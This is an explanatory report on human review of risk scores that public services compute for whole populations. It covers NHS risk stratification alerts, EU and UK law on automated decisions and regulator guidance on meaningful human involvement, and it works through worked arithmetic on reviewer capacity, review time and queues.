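# Human review of population-scale risk predictions in public services

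## What does it mean to review every prediction?

Many public bodies hold records on everyone they serve, such as every patient on a doctor's list, every benefit claimant or every family with a newborn. A population-scale model is a statistical model that scores everyone in these records, whether or not anyone has asked about them. Each person's risk score is an estimate of how likely a stated outcome is for them, such as an emergency hospital admission in the next year, a fraudulent claim or harm to a child. Staff use the scores to choose whom to contact, investigate or help.

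Public services now use these models routinely. In Scotland, a model called SPARRA estimates about 80% of residents' risk of needing urgent hospital care and updates their scores every month, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. UK central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence their decisions. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, reports that this public list held more than 100 systems by November 2025. The list includes tools for scoring Universal Credit claims, detecting welfare fraud and prioritising tax investigations, though not every tool on it scores a whole population.

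A common safeguard is to have a person check the model's output. The strictest form is per-case review, in which a person examines each prediction before it takes effect. This could mean a pharmacist ticking a box or a doctor spending half an hour with a patient, and it could cover everyone on the register or only the few people the model flags.

### Prediction, decision and action

Software first gathers records, the model turns each person's record into a score, and a rule then selects some people for action or review. The rule may be a threshold, which selects everyone above a set score, or a ranking, which selects a group such as the top 100 or the top 2%. The choice affects workload because the number of people above a threshold varies as scores change, while a ranking fixes the number in advance. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) ranked people this way when they assessed the newest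 version of SPARRA in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, and set no absolute cut-off for high risk.

So far there is only a prediction, such as a 30% chance that a patient will have an emergency admission within a year. A person or a rule still has to decide what to do about it, and then someone has to act, by making a phone call, ordering a blood test or opening a fraud inquiry. A sound prediction can lead to a bad decision. Liley and colleagues give the example of mild asthma, where long-term steroid tablets would lower a patient's risk of emergency admission but could do unacceptable harm. The people at highest risk are also not necessarily the people an intervention would help most.

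Separating the prediction from the decision also clarifies what a reviewer can correct. If a patient with a 30% risk score stays out of hospital, that does not show the score was wrong, because seven in ten such patients would be expected to stay out. Statisticians judge scores across many people, by checking whether about 30% of those scored at 30% go on to have the outcome (a property called calibration). A reviewer looking at one file cannot run that test, but can find a mistake in the record, a fact that was not included in the model's data, or a reason why the usual action would not suit this person.

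Taking no action is also an outcome for the people the rule does not select. It may be welcome when the model is used to detect fraud, but it may be a missed chance when the model is used to offer preventive care. NHS England's *Integrated Care Boards (ICBs) and risk stratification* acknowledges that risk stratification analyses some patients' data without leading to any care for them, so it treats the analysis as going beyond individual care.

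### From a GP record to an alert

In the NHS, risk stratification means running algorithms over patient data to find people at high risk who might benefit from early care from their GP. Integrated care boards (ICBs), the bodies that plan local health services in England, arrange it through approved suppliers. BSW Together's *Health risk screening, risk stratification and you*, a page for patients in Bath and North East Somerset, Swindon and Wiltshire, describes one arrangement from start to finish.

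The supplier, Prescribing Services Ltd, runs a system called Eclipse, which uses each patient's NHS number to link hospital attendance data to GP records, then replaces the identifying details with artificial ones. A formula produces a risk score for each patient. If a patient may be at high risk, the system sends a red or amber alert to the GP practice, where authorised staff can see who the patient is. A pharmacist, pharmacy technician or GP reviews the resulting report and decides what, if anything, to do. The patient may then get a call about a blood test or a change of medicine.

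NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *Risk Stratification* distinguishes case-finding, in which practice staff re-identify and contact individual patients, from commissioning, in which planners use the same scores without names to estimate what services an area will need. Review of individuals applies only to case-finding, because planners can't identify the patients.

Prescribing Services' *Radar500 Patient Safety Alerts User Guide* (2025) describes how a practice reviews its alerts. The alerts run over a weekend and stay on the screen until the next run, so staff have a week to deal with them. A member of staff opens an alert to see the patients it covers, and can click through to a summary of a patient's medicines, test results and conditions. The review form has a box for notes and a list of options that includes "No Action Needed", "Blood Test Requested", "Medication Altered", "Patient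 Called" and "Addressed". Staff can also exclude a patient from an alert for up to 12 months. Prescribing Services warns that the first run will always contain patients whom a practice may want to exclude, because the algorithm uses only the extracted data and takes in no free text or exemption codes. For instance, it cannot take into account a GP's typed note that a patient cannot tolerate the alternative drug.

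Before any reviewer opens the list, managers at the ICB can also switch off particular alerts, which still run but no longer appear in the practice's local list. Most patients registered with a practice don't prompt an alert in a given week. They have scores, but the review form is only for patients with alerts. So when an NHS body tells patients that staff review the results, it means that staff review the alerts. Reviewing every prediction, taken literally, would include the scores of all the other patients too.

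### Counting the flags that are right

The Health Economics Unit's *Risk stratification*, an NHS how-to guide, gives the example of 1,000 people, of whom 62 will have an emergency admission in the next 12 months. A widely used model, built on Welsh data from 2008, might correctly identify 14 of them if it selected the 62 people with the highest predicted risk.

| | Emergency admission | No emergency admission | Total |
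|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 14 | 48 | 62 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 890 | 938 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of the scored population for whom the outcome is true: 62 of 1,000, or 6.2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is true: 14 of 62, or about 23%.
- Recall is the share of all true cases that the model flags: again 14 of 62, or about 23%.

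Precision and recall are equal here only because the number of flags equals the number of admissions. Picking 62 people at random would find about four of the admissions, so the model is far better than chance. Still, most of the people it flags are not admitted, and it misses most of those who are. A newer model that analysts in Cheshire built on local data would find 17 of the admissions.

Lowering the threshold flags more people, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. The base rate matters just as much. In another of the Health Economics Unit's examples, 200 people in 1,000 have the outcome, and the model flags 323 people, 178 of them correctly. Recall is 89% and precision 55%. If only 20 people in 1,000 had the outcome, and the model caught true cases and wrongly flagged others at the same rates, it would produce about 18 correct flags and 178 false ones, for a precision of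 about 9%. The model would still tell people apart equally well, but its precision would fall because the outcome was rarer, and many of the outcomes that worry public bodies are rare.

In the first table, the model wrongly flags 48 people and misses another 48. If a practice reviews only the flagged people, a good reviewer can remove some of the 48 flagged in error, which improves on the model's precision. However careful the staff are, this review cannot find any of the missed cases, because reviewers never see them.

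### How much a reviewer does

Review depth is how much a reviewer does on a case. At the shallowest level, the reviewer sees the score and knows that the person is on the list. At the next level, the reviewer looks at the score and whatever else is on the screen, and decides whether to agree with the score. A deeper review checks the inputs by going back to the underlying record to see whether the diagnosis is right, or whether a blood test that seems to be missing was done at the hospital. At the deepest level, the reviewer assesses the person afresh, by talking to them, examining them or ordering a test, and reaches a view without relying on the score.

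Staff can use the Eclipse form for any of these levels of review, but it does not record which one took place. "No Action Needed" is the right entry whether the reviewer glanced for ten seconds or spent twenty minutes in the patient's notes. "Addressed" gives no more detail, and it lapses after three months if the patient still meets the alert's criteria. A practice could complete every form every week, and its totals would show how many alerts staff had closed but not how closely they had reviewed them.

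The ICO reports that 84% of surveyed UK organisations that have adopted AI say they check automated outputs, and 67% say they do significant checking. Both figures are hard to interpret without a shared definition of how thorough a check should be.

Shallow review also raises doubts about who is deciding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process has in effect become automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias. Data protection law has its own test for when a person has really taken part in a decision.

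### Before, afterwards or on request

Review can happen before a decision takes effect, afterwards, or when the affected person asks for it. The EDPS regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, because someone can still step in before the output does harm. Later review can correct mistakes and reveal patterns in them, but by then the affected person has lived with the result for a while. Review on request depends on people knowing that a decision was made about them and thinking it worth challenging.

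Within a single system, staff can review some predictions before they take effect and others only afterwards. If a patient has an Eclipse alert, staff look at the case before anyone rings the patient. For a patient without an alert, the decision to do nothing takes effect as soon as the weekend run ends, so any review has to come later, perhaps because the patient turns up at the surgery with symptoms.

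Some patients can see their score. Otford Medical Practice (2026), a GP surgery using a different risk tool, tells patients that they may notice a score in their online record and that it does not decide their care on its own. Patients in the Eclipse area can opt out of the programme, which removes their data from the scoring but does not lead to a review of any past score.

### What review is for

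People who call for human review tend to want several things from it, and these do not all need the same depth.

One purpose of review is to catch errors. A reviewer may spot an absurd one at a glance, such as an alert for a patient who has died. But most errors in the data will look normal on the screen, and reviewers have to check the inputs to find them.

A reviewer can also add facts that the model lacks. Scotland does not collect GP data centrally, apart from prescriptions, so Liley and colleagues had no blood test results, smoking status or family histories for the SPARRA model, although earlier research had found all of these useful for predicting emergency admissions. A GP often has this information, but has to open the record, and sometimes ask the patient, to add anything to the data that produced the score.

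Review may also be meant to give the person a hearing. Careful reading is not enough for this, because someone must contact the person, listen, and be willing to change course. A hearing may seem minor for a blood test, which the patient can discuss or refuse, but it is a large part of treating someone fairly in a fraud inquiry or a decision about a child.

Finally, review is supposed to make a named person answerable for the decision. This seems the easiest aim to meet on paper, because it takes only a signature. The EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability, and points out that operators may hesitate to override a system's output for fear of being blamed if it later proves right. It seems fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if they had the authority to reject the prediction and had looked closely enough to have a reason for doing so.

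An organisation can therefore review every flag, truthfully report that it has done so, and still give nobody a hearing.

### A register and a referral

People often picture human review as a caseworker consulting a score about a case they already have. Reviewing population-scale predictions is different. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a model of each type, which makes the two easy to compare.

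Allegheny County's child welfare office has used its screening tool since August 2016 (Allegheny County DHS, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The tool helps staff decide how to respond to reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Its score can set a default decision (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). If the score is between 18 and 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the software defaults to accepting the report for further action. If the score is between 1 and 12 and all the children are at least seven, the default is to screen the report out. Supervisors can override these defaults and regularly do.

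Hello Baby is Allegheny County's voluntary support programme for families with newborns. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Allegheny County DHS, 2020) describes a model that uses universal county records to prioritise families with higher needs for the programme's more intensive tiers. In a reply to an ethics review, Allegheny County DHS (2020) confirmed that parents can opt out of the model or turn down the services.

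When someone reports abuse, a worker has to decide about that family whether or not a score exists. The worker can compare the score with the caller's account, and the workload depends on how many people call. When a model instead scores everyone in a register, the score may be the only reason anyone opens a file. Without a caller or an allegation, a reviewer who wants an independent view has to gather information from scratch, and the number of predictions depends on how many people the county has records for. Families whom the Hello Baby model ranks low can still phone the support line themselves, or a midwife or doctor can refer them. In those cases the parent or the professional notices what the model missed, rather than a reviewer of scores.

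## When does the law require a person in every case?

Data protection law does not require a person to check every score a model produces. The duty depends on what happens to someone as a result of the score, and on whether a person takes a real part in the decision first. In the EU, a public body generally needs a law that allows it to make a serious decision without human involvement. In the UK, since February 2026, organisations can automate most such decisions as long as the people affected can find out about them and challenge them.

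### The EU ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that this right operates as a general ban, so people do not have to claim it. A person must review the outcome before the decision is final unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the affected person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under EU guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so someone who simply applies the automated result does not count.

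A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal position, as a tax assessment, a fine or a permit does. It is harder to say which other effects are "similarly significant". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, gives examples in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the Dutch finance ministry. Extra questions about an application are normally not significant, nor is a routine check that the applicant could have expected. But an Amsterdam appeal court found significant effects in cases about the taxi apps Ola and Uber, where automated decisions affected drivers' income or involved accusations that could lead to them losing their licence. The authority adds that whether the ban applies depends on how this kind of decision could affect people, regardless of how it affected a particular person.

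### When a score counts as a decision

A ban on automated decisions can still apply when one organisation calculates a score and another employs someone to act on it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates how creditworthy people are, and banks use the result when they decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice depends mainly on it, even though a person at the bank takes the final step. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes the condition as a bank almost always following the score.

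The same reasoning can apply inside a single public body. If a fraud team investigates nearly everyone the model flags, and an investigation has serious consequences, the flag is arguably the decision and the caseworker only carries it out. The legal status of a score therefore depends on how staff use it, and nobody can determine that from the model or its documentation. Staff may agree with the model often because they looked carefully and found it right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they are deferring to it. But an organisation will struggle to make that argument if it cannot show what its staff looked at.

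### What follows for a model that scores everyone

The Dutch advice deals with a system of this kind. Software checks every income tax return against a set of selection rules. If no rule matches, it issues the tax assessment without anyone looking at the return; otherwise it sets the return aside, and an official may check it by hand. Some rules rest on generalisations, such as that first-time homeowners often make mistakes on their returns. Applying such a generalisation to an individual is profiling, which means using personal data automatically to analyse or predict something about a person.

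According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a system that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99%, by giving them a low-risk profile. Article 22 bans profiling only when it automatically leads to serious consequences, so the authority looks at the consequences for each group of taxpayers.

Taxpayers who are not flagged receive a computer-generated assessment, which has legal effect. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that are not based on profiling. The authority considers that these assessments qualify because the amount comes from facts that the taxpayer, an employer or a bank supplied. The low-risk profile does not affect the amount. For flagged taxpayers, an official decides after checking at least whether the assumption behind the flag is true of that person. This is meaningful human involvement, provided the official knows how the selection rule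 works.

The flag may also have effects of its own. Extra questions and a later assessment are not normally significant. The effects would be significant if a flag in one year led to flags and full checks in the following years, or if the tax authority shared the risk label with other agencies.

So nobody has to look at every return. In the authority's view, a public body can let software choose whom to examine, without a specific law, if it meets five conditions:

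- It has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically for discrimination anyway.
- Being selected has consequences for someone only after meaningful human involvement.
- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- People can find out that the selection took place.

The third condition rules out some arrangements that look like human review. If the computer's output in effect determines who gets a home visit, and the official does not know how the selection rule works, the decision is solely automated even though an official makes the visit.

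This reasoning works well for tax because a taxpayer the software passes over gets the assessment their return implies. In preventive care, a person who is passed over can miss out on help, so whether Article 22 applies would depend on how much they stood to lose. The loss of a phone call about a blood test is probably too small, but the loss of a place on a scarce, intensive programme might be enough.

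The Dutch advice is a regulator's reading, and no court has confirmed it. The Dutch state's lawyers were more cautious. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) reports that they thought automated risk selection could probably amount to automated decision-making under Article 22, and noted that the courts had not yet settled the meaning of the terms.

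Drouen and colleagues also surveyed Dutch public service bodies and held group interviews with 11 of them. Many of these bodies said that they use flags only to prioritise staff time, and that officials treat a flagged file like any other. The researchers did not test this, and only 42% of the bodies they approached answered the full questionnaire. If officials do read flagged files differently, they are a weaker safeguard than the third condition assumes.

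### The choice in UK law

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon. The ICO described the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

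Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person affected and to let them make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest the decision. These duties do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, so an organisation can either involve a human meaningfully in each decision or automate the decision and provide the safeguards.

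That choice is narrower for health services. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use special category data, which includes health data such as GP records. An organisation can make a significant decision of this kind only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If an NHS body made such a decision about a patient using a risk score from GP records, it would have to meet one of these conditions as well as provide the four safeguards.

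The Act also has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. It seems a decision would not count as entirely automated if a reviewer had that opportunity but never used it. Ordinary public bodies must meet the stricter test of meaningful human involvement, although Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

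### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The ICO published its draft interpretation of the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026, in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under this draft, a reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision.

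Leiu reads the draft as applying this test to every decision, and the ICO's text confirms that reviewers should apply the criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. An organisation can still use spot checks to monitor a system, but if it checks only 5% of decisions, the other 95% are solely automated, and the safeguards apply to those that are significant.

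Review also has to come before the decision takes effect. Helping to design the system does not count, because designers do their work long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Similarly, a manager who sets the score above which the model flags people has made a choice about the system, but has not considered any of the people it flags. The ICO accepts that software can apply a simple rule without making a decision, as when a shop's system rejects a type of card that the shop doesn't take. But it treats an evaluation of someone's personal information, such as a judgement that a tenant is high-risk, as a decision by the system.

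Another passage of the draft could matter more for population-scale models. Similar decisions made at scale may affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all these decisions unless they are confident that they can identify the people who will be significantly affected. Its list of effects to consider includes access to medical interventions and their allocation. On this approach, a body that uses scores to ration a valuable service might owe safeguards to the people the model ranks low as well as to those it selects.

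This is still a draft. The ICO's consultation ran until 29 May 2026, and the old guidance remains available until the new version is final. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which Leiu expected later in 2026. Neither the final guidance nor the code had appeared by mid-November. The ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists its AI and automated decision-making guidance as forthcoming.

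### Green, amber and red candidates

The ICO's clearest illustration of the test comes from recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report the ICO published alongside the draft guidance, examines how employers use tools that score job applicants. Most employers believed the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that many of the decisions were solely automated in practice.

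In a case study by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a tool gives each candidate an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager can see each candidate's score and answers, and has been trained to review them all. In practice, the manager looks at the green candidates first, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, so the law treats them as solely automated decisions.

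The employer in this example was right to give the manager training, the authority to disagree with the tool, and the candidates' answers on the screen. But the manager does not pay attention to the red candidates. The same manager, using the same tool on the same afternoon, can make a human decision about one applicant and pass on an automated decision about the next. The test applies to each candidate, so an employer cannot settle whether a decision was automated by describing its process in general terms.

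The ICO contrasts this with meaningful involvement, where a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides about each candidate. Employers who can't do this for everyone have to apply the safeguards instead.

In public services, the people most like the red candidates are those whom a preventive programme ranks low. However, the job candidates asked for a decision and were rejected, whereas most people on a health register never asked for anything.

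### How long should a reviewer have?

The ICO's criteria do not specify how much time a reviewer needs. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), the Dutch authority's consultation draft, argues that review becomes less meaningful as reviewers have less time for each decision, but it sets no minimum time because the right amount depends on the context. It tells organisations to ask how long reviewers usually have, whether that suits the nature of the decision, how many cases they assess in a day, and whether they must complete a minimum number each day. It warns that such targets may leave reviewers too little time to make a well-informed decision.

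The final version came out in July 2025, and the press release announcing it, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), again mentions that time constraints can affect the outcome. A few weeks later, the regulator sent the Dutch tax authority *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which says that a decision may count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the official involved. A public body could therefore give its reviewers full authority and good training and still fail the test because it has given them too many cases.

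The same document shows that a large public body may not know whether it complies. The tax authority used more than 100 selection tools, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. By its own account, more than three-quarters of the tools had human involvement, nearly 15% had none, and it did not know whether a small number did. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not treat the 15% as automatically unlawful, since some tools may not have significant effects. It told the tax authority to find out whether they did, and whether the human involvement reported for the other tools was meaningful. It asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

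The authority seems to have relaxed one of its demands. In 2024 it advised that an official who did not know precisely how a selection rule worked was not meaningfully involved. In its 2025 document it asked only for a broad understanding. That is more realistic for a caseworker, particularly where machine learning has set the weights, but it may not be enough to tell when the tool has gone wrong in a particular case.

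### Oversight of the system under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Levitina explains that the people who oversee these systems need competence, training and authority. Article 14 generally requires capable oversight of the system, not a person's approval of each output. For example, an overseer might notice a sudden rise in flags from one district and have the system stopped without having read any individual file.

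The GDPR and the AI Act can apply to the same model, and complying with one does not ensure compliance with the other. A team that monitors a benefit fraud model well may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, while the individual decisions that follow from the model's flags are still solely automated under the GDPR. Conversely, caseworkers could review every flag carefully while nobody notices that the model misses most of the cases in one part of the country. The EU postponed the start of the high-risk duties when it amended the AI Act in 2026, so the GDPR is the main source of obligations for now.

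### Does a strict rule encourage token review?

One objection to requiring a person in every case is that it may make review worse. Suppose a public body has thousands of flags, too few staff to examine them properly, and no legal power to act on them automatically. It could review fewer cases, hire more people or ask for legislation, but it is cheaper and quicker to have existing staff click through every flag. The body can then report full compliance because every file carries a reviewer's name.

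The law can make sham reviews more attractive. Levitina points out that adding a person to a decision takes it outside Article 22, and that on a narrow reading the organisation then no longer has to tell people that it uses automated decision-making. People who don't know about the automation can hardly complain that the review was a sham. She calls the broader risk "compliance washing", in which organisations prioritise formal compliance over protecting people.

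The ICO found that employers often lacked the human involvement they claimed to have in recruitment, which fits this account. Its impact assessment also remarks that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, which keeps them outside the rules on automated decisions. But neither shows that the legal rule caused the token review. A hiring manager with 400 applications has good reason to skip the ones rated red, whatever the law requires. Evidence on how reviewers behave in public services is a better guide to how common token review is.

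Regulators say that token human review does not exempt an organisation from Article 22. The EU guidelines, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, state that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". If a reviewer only glances at a file, the decision is still solely automated and Article 22 still applies. The ICO says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accept that they are automating the decisions and apply the safeguards.

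This is a good answer where both options exist. An organisation that cannot review every case can lawfully automate the decision instead of pretending to review it, and the people affected at least learn that a machine made the decision. The answer is weaker where the law rules out automation, as it often does for UK decisions that use health data. It is also weaker for EU public bodies. The Dutch tax authority, for example, generally cannot rely on contract or consent, so it needs a law if it wants to automate a significant decision based on profiling. To limit the side effects of a flag, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens instead suggests changing the selection rules or the checks that follow, so that the flag alone has less effect on people. It recommends new legislation only when those effects are really necessary, for instance to combat fraud.

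The law also depends on somebody noticing when a reviewer is there in name only. A policy document will not show this, so a regulator has to look at how long reviewers spend and what they open, as the ICO did with employers. The safeguards help only people who use their right to contest a decision. Levitina proposes that organisations tell people about automation in every case and explain how much of the decision a person made, which would remove one incentive to add a token reviewer.

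## How many reviewers would it take?

A public body can work out whether it has enough reviewers before any review begins. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases that need review in a period, L is the time one case takes at the required depth, and C is review capacity, the total reviewer time available in the period. If V × L is larger than C, the body cannot review every case at the required depth. Coverage, the share of cases that do get this review, is then at most C/(VL).

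Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions because nobody has measured their limits. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but L is uncertain because nobody can say how long a proper review takes before deciding what it has to achieve.

### An invented office

Suppose an office scores 200,000 people every month and has 20 reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for reviewing, or 2,400 hours in total. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing everyone would take about 66,700 hours a month, which is the work of 556 reviewers. These figures are invented.

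The actual team could divide its time equally, which would give each case 43 seconds. Or it could review 7,200 people's cases properly and leave the other 192,800 unreviewed.

| Time per case | Reviewers needed for everyone | Coverage with 20 reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 43 seconds | 20 | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 139 | 14.4% |
| 20 minutes | 556 | 3.6% |
| 1 hour | 1,667 | 1.2% |

Ordinary management could not close this gap. Even if the office doubled its team and halved the time per case to ten minutes, it would review only 14.4% of the register.

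The risk scores help the office choose which 7,200 people to review. Suppose the base rate is 2%, which makes 4,000 true cases, and the precision among the 7,200 highest scores is 25%. The reviewers then see 1,800 true cases and miss 2,200. A random selection of the same size would contain about 144, so the scores give reviewers more than twelve times as many true cases for the same amount of work. Still, over half of the true cases never reach a reviewer, and the team spends three-quarters of its hours on people who are not true cases. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every true case they see.

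The workload depends on which predictions the office has promised to review. If it acts only on people who score above a threshold, and 10,000 people do, then 28 reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each person. A manager who lowers the threshold enough to flag 20,000 people doubles the staff needed, perhaps without noticing.

### How long should each review take?

There may be a better compromise between spending 43 seconds on everyone and 20 minutes on a few. To find it, the office needs a rough estimate of how the chance of catching an error grows with review time. An error here means anything wrong with the case that a careful reviewer could find, such as a diagnosis in the wrong patient's record.

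Suppose a reviewer needs a set-up time, s, to open the file and understand it, and can find nothing before then. After that, the chance of catching an error rises quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple curve with this shape is:

d(t) = 1 − exp(−(t − s)/k) when t is longer than s, and zero otherwise.

Here t is the total time spent on the case, and k sets how quickly the reviewer makes progress. The chance of detection reaches 63% at k minutes after set-up and 95% at 3k minutes.

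A reviewer completes 60/t cases an hour, so the number of errors caught per hour is proportional to d(t)/t. A longer review raises d(t) but leaves time for fewer cases. The reviewer catches the most errors per hour when one more minute on the current case adds as much as an average minute of reviewing, or d′(t) = d(t)/t. With u = (t − s)/k, this condition becomes e^u = 1 + u + s/k.

When s and k are both five minutes, u is about 1.15, so the best review lasts about 11 minutes and catches 68% of the errors in the files it covers. The next table applies this to the invented office, assuming also that one case in ten contains an error, which makes 20,000 errors across the register.

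| Minutes per case | Cases reviewed | Chance of catching an error | Errors caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 200,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 28,800 | 0% | 0 |
| 7 | 20,600 | 33% | 680 |
| 10.7 | 13,400 | 68% | 915 |
| 20 | 7,200 | 95% | 684 |
| 30 | 4,800 | 99% | 477 |

With 43-second reviews, the team can cover everyone but catches no errors. With 20-minute reviews, it catches a quarter fewer errors in total than with 11-minute reviews, but the people it covers are much safer because it misses only 5% of the errors in their files instead of 32%. An office that wants to remove as many errors as possible would choose 11 minutes. If each review has to justify a serious decision about someone, 20 minutes may be the better choice. Either way, the team catches fewer than 5% of all the errors on the register.

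The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the set-up time. If better software cut set-up from five minutes to one, the best review would take about four minutes and the same team would catch roughly 1,600 errors. To match that with the old software, the office would have to hire about 16 more reviewers.

With no set-up time, the best policy would instead be to look at every case briefly, because the first seconds on each would be the most productive. With k still at five minutes, spending 43 seconds on each of the 200,000 cases would catch about 2,700 errors, compared with about 700 from spending 20 minutes on each of 7,200 cases. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a curve of this kind, without set-up time, in their model of people checking AI-drafted work.

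The case against skimming every file depends on reviewers needing set-up time before they can catch errors. They probably do for errors that show up only in the underlying record, but a five-minute cut-off is too strict for absurd errors, which reviewers can spot sooner. Experiments on time pressure are a better guide to what short reviews catch than any assumed curve relating review time to errors caught.

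The calculation also assumes that every case is equally likely to contain an error and that every error is equally worth catching. If staff know where errors are common or harmful, they can do better by choosing the cases where they expect review to bring the most benefit.

### When cases keep arriving

The invented office knows its workload on the first of the month. Other teams get cases one at a time, for example when people make new benefit claims. These teams can have enough hours on average and still keep people waiting, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others.

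Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for a single reviewer whose cases arrive at random:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

The load, ρ, is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming cases take up. The variability of review times, c, is their standard deviation divided by their average. If reviews take 20 minutes on average and c is 1, the middle term equals 1, and a case waits an average of 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time. The average wait rises to 3 working hours at 90% load, over 6 at 95% and 33 at 99%. At 100% load, the queue grows without limit.

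A reviewer with 120 hours a month can complete 360 reviews that average 20 minutes each. At 324 cases a month, the load is 90%. Adding 18 cases raises it to 95% and more than doubles the wait. At 90% load, reviewers are idle for a tenth of the day, which keeps the queue short, though a manager might mistake that time for spare capacity. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still climb steeply near full load.

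A team that shares one queue has shorter waits than a lone reviewer at the same load, because whoever is free takes the next case. Cases must still arrive more slowly than the whole team can complete them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) applies this condition to a system that refers uncertain cases to experts. When the experts run out of time, the proposed system allows more mistakes in its own decisions so that it refers fewer cases. This keeps the queue stable, but the staffing level then determines which cases count as too uncertain for the machine.

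People may make a similar adjustment without anyone telling them to. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a minute spent on one case delays everyone behind it, so a sensible reviewer checks a case only if the risk of error is high enough to justify the delay. That threshold rises as the queue grows. In one of their simulations, it rose from an 11% chance of error to 33% when risky cases became more common. The reviewer would then let through a case with a 25% chance of error, which they would have checked before. Reviewers in the model check less because each check holds up more cases, not because they are lazy or trust the machine too much. As a result, they become less willing to check a case even though more cases need checking.

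The model also includes repeat work, which staffing plans can easily leave out. Missed errors may come back as complaints or corrections and take up the same team's time. In one illustration, the initial check takes 30 minutes and 15% of cases return for more work, which raises the average to 51 minutes per case. A manager who planned for 30 minutes would need 70% more capacity than expected. L in the constraint should therefore include the time the team will later spend on errors it missed.

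### When the workload grows

Naito worries more about a workload that compounds. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. This happens after t years, where (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at). Here g is the yearly growth rate of the load, s is now the starting capacity divided by the starting load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the starting capacity.

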